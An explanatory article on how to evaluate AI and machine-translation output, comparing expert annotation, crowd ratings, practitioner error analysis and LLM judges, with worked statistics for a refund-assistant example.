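| Translation A | Wrong month (accuracy, major); missing full stop (punctuation, minor) | 5 + 0.1 = 5.1 |
| Translation B | Word order in both sentences (grammar, two minor); "article" for "item" (terminology, minor) | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

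A lower score is better, so B ranks above A, although someone skimming the two would probably prefer A. If one of three translators overlooked the wrong month, A's average would fall to about 3.4, still worse than B's score.

The result depends on the weights. If a major error counted for only two points, A would score 2.1 and win. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems. That is a sensible statistical reason, but it doesn't show that a wrong month is five times as bad as clumsy word order, and a shop with an angry customer might consider it fifty times as bad.

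### Professionals, crowds and metrics in 2020

The translations came from the 2020 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT. Crowd workers had judged the Chinese articles for the contest by comparing each translation with an English version that a person had written. Freitag and colleagues also had new crowd workers and a separate group of professionals rate every passage from 0 to 6. These are the places that five of the ten translations took:

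| Chinese to English | Contest's crowd | New crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translator A | not ranked | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human translator B | 9 (last) | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The new crowd and the first group of professionals used the same scale but ranked the translations very differently. This may be partly because three professionals rated each passage but only one crowd worker did. The two groups of professionals used different methods but produced nearly the same ranking, so for ranking these systems, hiring professionals seems to have mattered more than having them mark errors. The choice of method mattered more for individual passages, where the two groups' scores matched only moderately.

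*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) suggests why crowd workers struggled. The studies that supported using them tested older, weaker systems. Most bilingual people can probably spot a nonsensical translation, but a slightly wrong legal term is much harder to notice.

Automatic metrics reproduced the professionals' ranking better than the contest's human raters did. For machine translations into German, the average metric put about 82% of pairs in the same order as the professionals. When the researchers added human translations, this fell to about 56%, close to guessing. The metrics largely failed to rank the human translations above all the machine ones, where the professionals had placed them.

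That last finding is now out of date. At WMT in 2025, annotators put the human translation in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs.

### How the translation contest works now

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes human evaluations for 16 language pairs. Two used MQM. The rest used a cheaper method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which annotators mark major and minor errors without sorting them into categories and then score the passage from 0 to 100. Two annotators score each passage. Everyone working on a language pair also completes the same set of passages, which lets the organisers estimate how strict and how reliable each person is.

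For some language pairs the annotators were professional translators, for some they were linguists and students from a university, and for some they were bilingual people who had performed well on a crowdsourcing platform. The word "expert" can therefore cover very different levels of skill, even within one contest.

Annotation is slow. For English to Japanese, annotators made 7,182 judgements at an average of 89 seconds each, about 178 hours in total. To save effort, the organisers used automatic metrics to choose roughly 18 systems per language pair for people to assess.

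Those metrics ranked a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT first for every language pair but one. Its developers had trained it using similar metrics, which probably inflated its scores. Human annotators preferred Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overall. The metrics and the annotators disagreed most on Egyptian Arabic, where the metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first and the annotators gave it 3.2 points out of 100. Systems often produced standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and many metrics receive no information about the target language.

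WMT (2026) therefore planned to have people assess every system in this year's contest, except obviously broken ones, and to stop publishing preliminary rankings based on metrics. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a conference programme, lists an overview paper subtitled "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", which suggests that the organisers went ahead.

Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, propose spending more of the annotators' time on the best systems. Their method starts with a few ratings of every system, then chooses the next one to rate with a probability proportional to one divided by its current rank. With ten systems, the leader would get about 34% of the remaining ratings and the last-placed system about 3%. They prove that this split is best if the importance of ranking a system correctly falls with the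 square of its rank and all scores are equally noisy. They admit that the second condition fails in practice, but the method still ranked the top systems better in simulations on WMT data.

"Contrastive" means showing an annotator several translations of the same text at once. In the trials for *Contrastive ESA*, showing three at a time cut the average time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds. It also reduced the gap between two annotators' scores from 20 to 17 points. However, annotators marked fewer errors per passage (1.5 instead of 1.9), so their scores may have been closer partly because they skipped the same errors.

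### How far do experts agree?

WMT measures agreement by the correlation between annotators' scores, which is 1 if the scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. These are some of the results for 2025, all for translations from English:

| Target language | Annotators | Correlation | Lowest and highest average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 | 0.9 to 78.5 |
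| Bhojpuri | 4 | 0.85 | 1.7 to 94.9 |
| Icelandic | 5 | 0.69 | 10.5 to 87.5 |
| Ukrainian | 2 | 0.64 | 79.8 to 90.3 |
| Japanese | 40 | 0.28 | 67.8 to 89.2 |
| Chinese | 39 | 0.23 | 70.5 to 88.4 |
| Maasai | 4 | 0.17 | 0.5 to 9.8 |

The correlation is usually high when some translations are terrible and others are good, because the order is then easy to agree on. Ukrainian is an exception, though it had only two annotators. Experts agree much less where nearly all the systems are decent, as in Japanese and Chinese, and teams choosing between two good models are usually in that position. In Maasai, annotators gave even the human translation only 9.6 points out of 100. Either the translation was very poor or something was wrong with the annotation, and the annotators agreed too little for us to be confident in the scores.

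Physicians also disagree about AI models' medical answers. For OpenAI's HealthBench, two to five physicians judged whether an answer met a given criterion in each of 29,511 cases. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares each physician with the others using macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The physicians scored 0.672. Perfect agreement would score 1, and someone who guessed at random but said "met" as often as the physicians did would score about 0.5. HealthBench calls these criteria "consensus" criteria, so physicians can disagree about whether a particular answer meets a standard even when the standard has wide support.

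An LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.698 on the same test, slightly higher than the physicians. But when it graded one of OpenAI's models on the hard version of HealthBench, its score was 11.6 points higher than the one OpenAI had reported using another judge. A judge can therefore agree with physicians about as well as they agree with each other and still be unreliable for measuring a model's absolute performance.

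### When there is no single right label

Suppose two experts each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail and disagree on 30. Any verdict a grader gives on one of those 30 will match one expert and contradict the other. A grader can therefore match at most 170 of the 200 labels, or 85%. A team whose grader already matches 84% has almost nothing to gain from improving it, and it would be misleading to say the grader is "wrong" 16% of the time.

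Some disagreement between experts is error, though, which can be estimated by having each expert score the same item twice. Zouhar and colleagues did this for some translations in the English-to-Japanese trial, showing them one at a time. A translator's two scores differed by 9.7 points on average, compared with 20 points between different translators. By a rough calculation, translators' own inconsistency accounts for about a quarter of the variance between them, and lasting differences in strictness or opinion account for the rest. The share due to inconsistency may be higher, since some translators may have remembered their first score.

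Average scores can be useful even when individual labels aren't. If the disagreements in that trial were independent from passage to passage, the difference between two systems' average scores over its 97 passages would have a margin of error of about 5 points. That is small enough to distinguish the best system from the ninth, 14 points behind, but not from the second, 0.3 points behind. With 20 passages, about as many outputs as a practitioner might read, the margin would be about 11 points.

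Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking, one that puts about 95% of system pairs in the same order as their full study, needs 951 ratings per system for German and 3,720 for Chinese. According to MQM's own guidelines, having three annotators rate a passage costs about $1 in total, though costs vary a lot. At that rate, the ratings would cost roughly $320 per system for German and $1,240 for Chinese.

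### A researcher checks the annotators

The best way to compare practitioners with outside experts would be to have both grade the same outputs. The 2025 contest included something close to this. A machine translation researcher with translation experience reviewed the official annotations of the Serbian translations and found that annotators had left non-existent words unmarked and marked correct passages as errors. They had sometimes marked every word as wrong because a system used the Latin alphabet, although Serbian uses both Latin and Cyrillic.

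She then annotated 40 documents herself, in nine translations each:

| Translation | Official score | Researcher's score | Words in exceptionally good passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.8 | 82.8 | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.3 | 87.4 | 3.6% |
| Human | 86.8 | 86.9 | 4.2% |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 86.4 | 85.8 | 3.5% |
| Claude 4 | 85.9 | 63.2 | 0.3% |
| GemTrans | 84.2 | 81.1 | 5.7% |
| ONLINE-B | 84.0 | 70.7 | 0.4% |
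| UvA-MT | 81.7 | 64.8 | 1.2% |
| CUNI-SFT | 54.2 | 41.4 | 0.2% |

She and the official annotators ranked 30 of the 36 pairs of translations the same way. All six disagreements involved GPT-4.1 or Claude 4, which she rated much lower than they did. A team that only wanted to avoid the worst system would have made the same decision with either set of ratings, but a team choosing between Claude 4 and GemTrans would not have.

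The last column counts passages that departed from the English wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. The official method had no way to record these, but the researcher noticed them while marking errors and began marking them too. GemTrans, which was middling by error count, had the most.

The comparison is limited because she was one person and no second reader checked her work. But she is a researcher who used the contest's own method, so her evaluation was more systematic than a vibe check. The four official annotators were skilled members of a crowdsourcing platform, not necessarily professional translators. Her scores alone aren't enough to settle who was right about Claude 4. The non-existent words are better evidence, because any Serbian speaker can confirm that they don't exist.

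In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, the company's AI-assisted researcher found fewer faults in the benchmark's tasks than the outside engineers did. Two cases are too few to show in which direction practitioners' judgements usually differ, but they show that replacing one group with the other can change the result.

### What does annotation gain and lose?

The best argument for annotation is that researchers can measure its reliability. Kocmi and colleagues could report that their Chinese annotators agreed poorly, so readers can discount the results accordingly. OpenAI couldn't have given a similar figure for its testers' feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off. Using several annotators also stops one person's dislike of, say, exclamation marks from deciding the result. The labels also stay useful for years. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes automatic translation metrics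 trained on ratings from a decade of WMT contests.

The main argument against systematic annotation is that the team has to choose the categories before the main round, and annotators tend to find what they are looking for. MQM includes a category for "any other issues", but it accounted for only 0.5% of the errors in the German translations and 0.1% in those from Chinese. That may mean the list was nearly complete, or that annotators rarely use a category with no description. In the 2025 contest, literary texts got the highest scores of any text type. The organisers suspect this is partly because a translation can contain no errors and still lose the author's voice.

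Good agreement between annotators wouldn't reveal such a gap in the guidelines. Changing the guidelines can also change which system ranks first. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares several expert methods and finds that they rank the same systems inconsistently, which makes it hard to say which system is best.

Experts can avoid fixed categories by comparing whole pieces of work. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI had industry professionals compare work produced by people and by AI models. A professional who picks the better of two reports can take into account a fault nobody anticipated. But developers learn little from a preference about what to fix unless the expert also explains it. Expert time is scarce here too, and OpenAI released an automatic grader so that other teams could score their models without hiring professionals.

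In the refund example, annotators with a checklist covering accuracy, grammar and politeness would probably have passed the new answers, because every statement was true and polite. The colleague noticed the buried date because she was reading without a checklist, but she couldn't say how often the date was buried across thousands of answers, or whether other people would consider it a fault. Annotators could answer both questions once the fault was on their checklist.

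The table below gives a rough comparison. Its entries are overall judgements, and a particular project could do much better or worse.

| | Practitioner reading | Crowd ratings | Expert annotation | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Under an hour for a few dozen outputs | Usually days | Days to weeks, plus time to write guidelines | Minutes |
| Cost | A little staff time | Low per rating | High | Very low |
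| Validity | Good for visible faults, poor for forecasts, and rarely checked | Poor for subtle faults | Usually the best, if the guidelines cover what matters | Varies; poor if developers trained the model to please similar judges |
| Repeatability | Usually unknown | Low for one rater, better for averages | Measured; often modest for single outputs, better for averages | Good with identical inputs, but the prompt, the order of answers and the choice of judge can change the result |
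| Noticing an unforeseen fault | Best | Poor | Limited by the categories, though a pilot helps | Poor unless the prompt mentions it |

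## How can a small team make its judgement checkable?

A small team usually can't pay several trained annotators, but it can copy some of the safeguards that make the annotators' work checkable. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, describe a method that needs little more than one knowledgeable reader. She reads real conversations, notes whatever went wrong, groups the notes into kinds of failure and counts them. The method doesn't include a second reader or hiding which version produced an answer. Both are worth adding when a team compares two versions and someone hopes one of them will win.

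### Reading the answers

The refund team wants to know whether asking for more detail made its assistant worse. Suppose an engineer picks 50 of last month's customer questions at random and has the old and new versions answer each one. He shuffles the 100 answers, removes anything that identifies the version, and keeps a record of which version wrote each answer. The colleague who complained about the buried date grades them without seeing that record. She can often guess the version from the length, so the blinding is imperfect, but having to guess still makes it harder for her to favour one version.

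The engineer also collects 20 conversations that ended in a complaint or a request for a human. These reveal serious faults quickly, but the engineer has to keep them separate from the 100 random answers. If 12 of the 20 conversations and 28 of the random answers are bad, combining them would raise the apparent failure rate from 28% to 33%.

The colleague passes or fails each answer and writes a sentence saying why. The notes can be informal. In the Lenny's Podcast episode *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders* (2025), Husain demonstrates this on real conversations from Nurture Boss, an AI assistant for people who manage rented apartments. A would-be tenant asked for a one-bedroom apartment with a study. The assistant correctly said that it had none listed, and the conversation ended there. Husain wrote that the assistant should have handed the customer to a person,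 because the product is supposed to help managers find tenants. Many people would have passed this answer. In another conversation, the assistant offered a virtual tour that didn't exist.

Shankar said on the podcast that she would bet money on ChatGPT finding nothing wrong with the second conversation, because it wouldn't know that there was no tour. Models have improved since, and somebody could give one a list of the tours. But *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) still advises reading at least the first 30 conversations without a model's help, partly because its guesses could bias the reader. After that, a model can search the rest for similar faults while the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion.

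Writing down the reasons for a judgement is hard. In *MetricMate*, by Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, six people reviewed 50 replies from a chatbot that collects information from hospital patients. They could easily pick out bad replies but struggled to say what was bad about them. One objected to a reply containing "it sucks" but couldn't name the rule it broke. Reasons are still worth writing down because a colleague can dispute them, which is hard to do with a "fail" that has no explanation.

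Husain and Shankar suggest saving time by noting only the first thing that goes wrong in a conversation, since an early mistake often causes later ones. A team that does this will undercount faults that tend to come late.

### Counting the failures and fixing the rules

The colleague then sorts her reasons into groups, perhaps with an LLM's help, and the engineer uses his key to split the counts by version:

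| Main reason for failing | Old version (50 answers) | New version (50 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to tell when the money will arrive | 2 | 13 |
| Wrong time limit for returns | 3 | 2 |
| Should have passed the customer to a person | 3 | 3 |
| Offered something the shop doesn't do | 1 | 1 |
| All failures | 9 | 19 |

An engineer can act on this table more easily than on failure rates of 18% and 38%. Those rates alone would leave the team in the results-actionability gap. The obvious fix is to tell the assistant to give the date first. Shankar says she usually ends up with only four to seven LLM judges per product, because many faults disappear once somebody corrects the prompt.

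Before trusting the counts, the colleague has to correct for criteria drift, the change in her standards as she grades. Suppose the buried date began to bother her only after 40 answers. She writes down a rule that fails any answer whose first two sentences don't tell the customer when the money will arrive. Then she regrades the first 40 answers under that rule, still without knowing which version wrote them. The new verdicts should replace the old ones in the table.

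Regrading makes her consistent, but she wrote the rule after seeing these answers, so they aren't a fair test of which version is better. The engineer draws another 50 questions, and she grades both versions' answers under rules she can no longer change. This time both versions fail on six questions, the new one alone fails on 12, and the old one alone fails on three. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction, would happen about 3.5% of the time. That is reasonable evidence that the new version is worse by her rules, though a customer who wanted the full refund policy might not accept those rules.

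Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 100 conversations and continuing until further conversations show no new kinds of failure. This will find the common failures, but rare, serious ones are more likely to appear in complaints.

### Asking a second person

A second person now grades 40 of the answers using only the written rules, without seeing the colleague's verdicts. Suppose both pass 26 answers and both fail eight, only the colleague fails another four, and only the second person fails the remaining two. They agree on 85% of the answers, and their kappa is 0.625.

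The six disagreements will probably be more useful to the team than the kappa. In the hospital chatbot study, one participant wanted the chatbot to skip remarks such as "I am sorry you are not feeling well" and get to the point, while two others valued them as empathy. More careful reading wouldn't resolve that, so somebody has to decide what the product should do. Husain and Shankar's "benevolent dictator" can still have the final say, since the second reader's role is to show which verdicts depend on who is reading.

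Once the two readers have clarified a rule, they should measure their agreement again on different answers. They have already discussed the first 40, so a higher kappa on those would be very weak evidence that the clarification helped.

The team should also keep the sample, the verdicts, the reasons, each version of the rules and the colleague's overall verdict before the release. If she makes a forecast, she should give a percentage, much as METR suggested for Anthropic's survey. Her colleagues can check a forecast such as "a 70% chance that refund complaints rise next month". After enough releases, they can count how often her warnings were right.

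### Extending the verdicts with an LLM judge

The colleague can't grade thousands of answers a week. A program can do some of the grading, such as comparing the time limit in an answer with the one in the shop's policy. It is harder to write a program that decides whether a customer would know when the money will arrive, because "five working days after we receive your parcel" may be clear enough without a date. The team could use an LLM judge for that.

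Anthropic recommends using a separate judge for each quality and letting each judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 human labels for each kind of failure. Suppose the colleague labels 200 of the new version's answers. The engineer draws examples for the judge's prompt from 40 of them, uses 80 to improve the prompt's wording, and saves the other 80 for a single final test. He needs the separate test because a judge tends to look better than it is on the answers he used to tune it.

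These are the results on the 80 held-out answers:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague passes (40) | 38 | 2 |
| Colleague fails (40) | 16 | 24 |

The judge agrees with the colleague on 62 of the 80 answers (78%). Shankar warns product managers not to accept a figure like that without seeing both kinds of error. Here the judge almost never fails a good answer, but it passes 40% of the bad ones.

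Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, which is 38/40 = 0.95. Specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails, 24/40 = 0.60. When the judge grades a large batch, the answers it passes are a mixture of good ones that it recognised and bad ones that it missed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

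true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge passes 80% of 1,000 new answers, the true share of good answers is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. As a check, if 727 answers are good and 273 are bad, the judge passes about 691 of the good ones and 109 of the bad ones, for a total of 800.

The judge's errors also make the difference between versions look smaller. If the judge passed 93% of the old version's answers, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the true rate would be about 96%. The team would see a gap of 13 points when the real gap was about 24. But a judge may well miss more buried dates in long answers than in short ones, so the team should measure the judge's errors separately for each version.

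Allowing for chance in all three numbers, the corrected rate of 73% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Most of that comes from having only 80 test labels, so running the judge on even a million answers would barely reduce it. If the colleague had graded 80 random answers herself, her margin would have been about 10 points, so for a single estimate, using this judge is less precise than grading by hand. The judge becomes worthwhile when the team uses it repeatedly, and only if its error rates stay roughly the same, which somebody should check with fresh labels after a big change.

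The formula fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge is then as likely to pass a bad answer as a good one. The choice of test answers can also skew the results. Only about a quarter of the new version's answers have a buried date, so the colleague would have to search for extra bad ones to get 40. If she found mostly obvious cases, the judge would seem better at catching bad answers than it is.

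A larger problem is that "true" here means only "what the colleague would have said", so the correction accounts for the judge's departures from her verdicts but not for her own mistakes. If the shop cuts its time limit for returns from 30 days to 14 and nobody tells her, she will pass answers that say 30 days, and a judge built on her labels will learn to pass them too. The judge could then score perfectly on the held-out test and still be wrong about every one of those answers.

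### Anthropic's advice on repeatable tests

Once a team knows how its assistant fails, it can turn the failures into tests to run after every change. Anthropic's January 2026 guide says that 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures are enough to start with, since early changes tend to have large effects. On a good task, two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

One of the guide's examples is a refund for a frustrated customer. An LLM judge grades whether the assistant showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and followed the shop's policy. Programs check that the refund went through, that the assistant verified the customer's identity, and that the amount was within a limit. The guide generally advises checking the result rather than requiring a fixed sequence of steps, because agents often find good methods that the test's designer didn't think of.

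Anthropic also advises testing both cases where an assistant should do something and cases where it shouldn't. If every customer in the refund team's tests deserves a refund, an assistant that refunds anyone who asks will pass them all. Anthropic had to balance its own tests this way to stop Claude from searching the web for answers it could give without searching.

Repeating each task matters too, because the same assistant can succeed once and fail the next time. An assistant that handles a task correctly 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of doing so three times in a row. That may be acceptable in a coding tool if the user can try again, but it is less acceptable when a customer is waiting for a refund.

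The team still needs to read transcripts. The guide suggests sampling them every week and checking that the failures seem fair. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grading was too rigid, some tasks were ambiguous and others impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the model less restrictive scaffolding, the model scored 95%.

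### Tools that turn impressions into tests

Several research projects try to automate part of this work. VibeCheck (Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) starts with pairs of answers from two models. An LLM proposes ways the models differ, such as how friendly they are or how much they explain. LLM judges then score the answers on each difference. The program looks for differences that the judges score consistently, that help tell the models apart, and that predict which answer people prefer.

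When VibeCheck compared Llama 3 70B with rival models, it described Llama as friendlier and funnier. From the differences it found, VibeCheck could identify which model had written an answer 80% of the time, but it predicted people's preferences only 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Later tools are meant to reflect particular people's standards more closely. EvalGen has its user grade outputs, and Itzhak and colleagues' pipeline rewrites the prompts to suit imaginary users.

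Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMetrics*, need fewer than 100 human ratings, which can be as simple as thumbs-up clicks. An LLM writes possible criteria for the task, and the program adds relevant ones from a library of 48 existing metrics. A regression then works out which combination best predicts the human ratings. The researchers compared the results with an ordinary LLM judge on five tasks, using the open model Qwen3-32B for both. These are the correlations with human ratings, on a measure called Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

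| Task | Ordinary LLM judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Helpful chatbot answers | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Product descriptions | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Code suggestions | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Travel plans | 0.28 | 0.37 |

AutoMetrics did better on every task, but the improvement was clearly larger than the margins of error only for code suggestions. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, its correlation for travel plans was slightly negative. Even the good results are modest. A correlation of 0.32 means putting about 66% of pairs in the same order as people did, ignoring ties. A team could use such a metric to suggest what its users value, or average its scores over many answers, but shouldn't use it to judge a single answer.

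Other tools, such as Docent from the nonprofit lab Transluce, search transcripts. A user describes a behaviour and a model looks for examples of it. Reading the examples is the natural way to check such a tool, but it doesn't reveal the ones the tool missed.

Suppose the refund team searches 1,000 conversations for customers who should have reached a person. The tool returns 40, and the colleague agrees with 30 of them. She then reads 100 of the other 960 at random and finds two more. That suggests the tool missed about 19 cases and found roughly 61% of all the cases there were. Because this estimate is based on only two misses, the true share could be from about 31% to 93%. The search is still a good way to collect examples, but the team shouldn't report 30 in 1,000, or 3%, as the failure rate.

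### Do good products need formal evaluations?

Some successful teams have relied on far fewer formal checks. In *Claude Code*, a 2025 Latent Space interview, the tool's lead engineer, Boris Cherny, explained how his team at Anthropic chose its method for searching a user's code. He said that letting the model run ordinary searches by itself beat the alternatives "by a lot". When the hosts asked on what benchmark, he said there were some internal ones but it was "mostly vibes".

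In Latent Space's *Amp* (2025), Thorsten Ball, the lead engineer of another coding agent, said that a core team of about eight people released changes 15 times a day without formal code reviews. The team relied on constantly using the product themselves, and he thought that this and fast feedback worked better than many established processes.

By September 2025, people were arguing on social media over whether good products need evals, with Claude Code as the favourite example of one that didn't. Shankar replied on Lenny's Podcast that Claude Code benefits from the coding tests Anthropic runs on the underlying models. She also suspected that its developers were collecting and studying faults that colleagues reported, which would be an informal kind of error analysis. Husain added that programmers who build a coding tool are experts in its output and use it all day, whereas doctors don't spend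 their days trying out unreliable medical chatbots. He also warned that many teams claim to rely on using their own product but don't use it intensively enough.

The point about programmers is the strongest of these. Shankar admitted she didn't know what the Claude Code team did. She and Husain also define evals so broadly, including A/B tests and regular reading of conversations, that almost any careful team is doing them. They also teach a popular course on evals. On the other side, *evals are a scam and were being gaslit* argues that most AI products don't need evals, although its writer, hacktrace, runs a startup that raised money to sell them.

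The blogger Steve thinks the backlash is really against "eval theatre". He says that most serious AI products now have a set of evals, but that many of these sets have never caught a problem or affected a decision. For example, a score rises from 0.71 to 0.74, but nobody would have done anything differently if it had fallen. That is a good reason to delete a useless test, but a weak reason not to measure how often the assistant fails.

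The Claude Code team has since moved towards formal testing. According to Anthropic's guide, the team began with feedback from staff and users, then added evals for narrow behaviours such as concision, and later for more complex ones such as over-engineering. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) asked Cat Wu whether the team could be sure that a prompt change was an improvement. She said the team didn't have complete confidence, but ran a set of outside evals and a larger internal set. It was also building tests for habits that users complained about, such as Claude Code telling them to go to sleep. The team still used the product every day, and released features only if enough of Anthropic's staff kept using them.

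The work can take a lot of time. Willison (2025) quotes Husain as saying that 60% to 80% of development time on his projects went to error analysis and evaluation. That figure includes understanding failures, which any team has to do to some extent.

Daily use is probably enough for a team whose members resemble their users, notice faults quickly and can reverse a bad change within hours. The refund team can reverse a change, but its members aren't waiting for refunds, so they could use the assistant all week without needing to know when their money will arrive.

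### When to pay for experts

The colleague's procedure can't catch errors that nobody on the team can recognise. If a customer asks whether the law entitles her to a refund after the shop's own time limit, a wrong answer may look as good as a right one. Two readers who don't know the law could still agree perfectly with each other and with an LLM judge.

The easiest remedy is to make an expert the main reader of the model's outputs. Lenny's Newsletter suggests a psychologist for a mental health chatbot and a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. Anthropic's guide names law, finance and healthcare as fields where structured studies need human experts. An expert supplies knowledge the team lacks, but still needs a second reader as much as a non-expert colleague does.

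The risk of serious harm is another reason to pay experts, even when the team knows the subject fairly well. A patient may not recover from a wrong dose, for example. Experts won't catch every rare fault, so the team also needs limits on what the system can do, such as requiring a person to approve each prescription.

Experts are also necessary when outsiders have to rely on the result. The refund team may know from experience that its colleague is careful, but a regulator or a hospital buying the software doesn't. Outsiders need several qualified people, preferably with no stake in the answer, who grade independently and whose level of agreement is published. Anthropic's staff knew Claude Opus 4.6 well, but METR still wanted evidence from outside the company.

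A team can pay experts to read only some of the answers. Anthropic suggests reserving structured human studies for checking LLM judges and for subjective work where agreement between people is the standard. The refund team could have lawyers label the held-out answers about customers' legal rights. If three lawyers each labelled 80 answers, at five minutes per answer, the work would take 20 hours in total.
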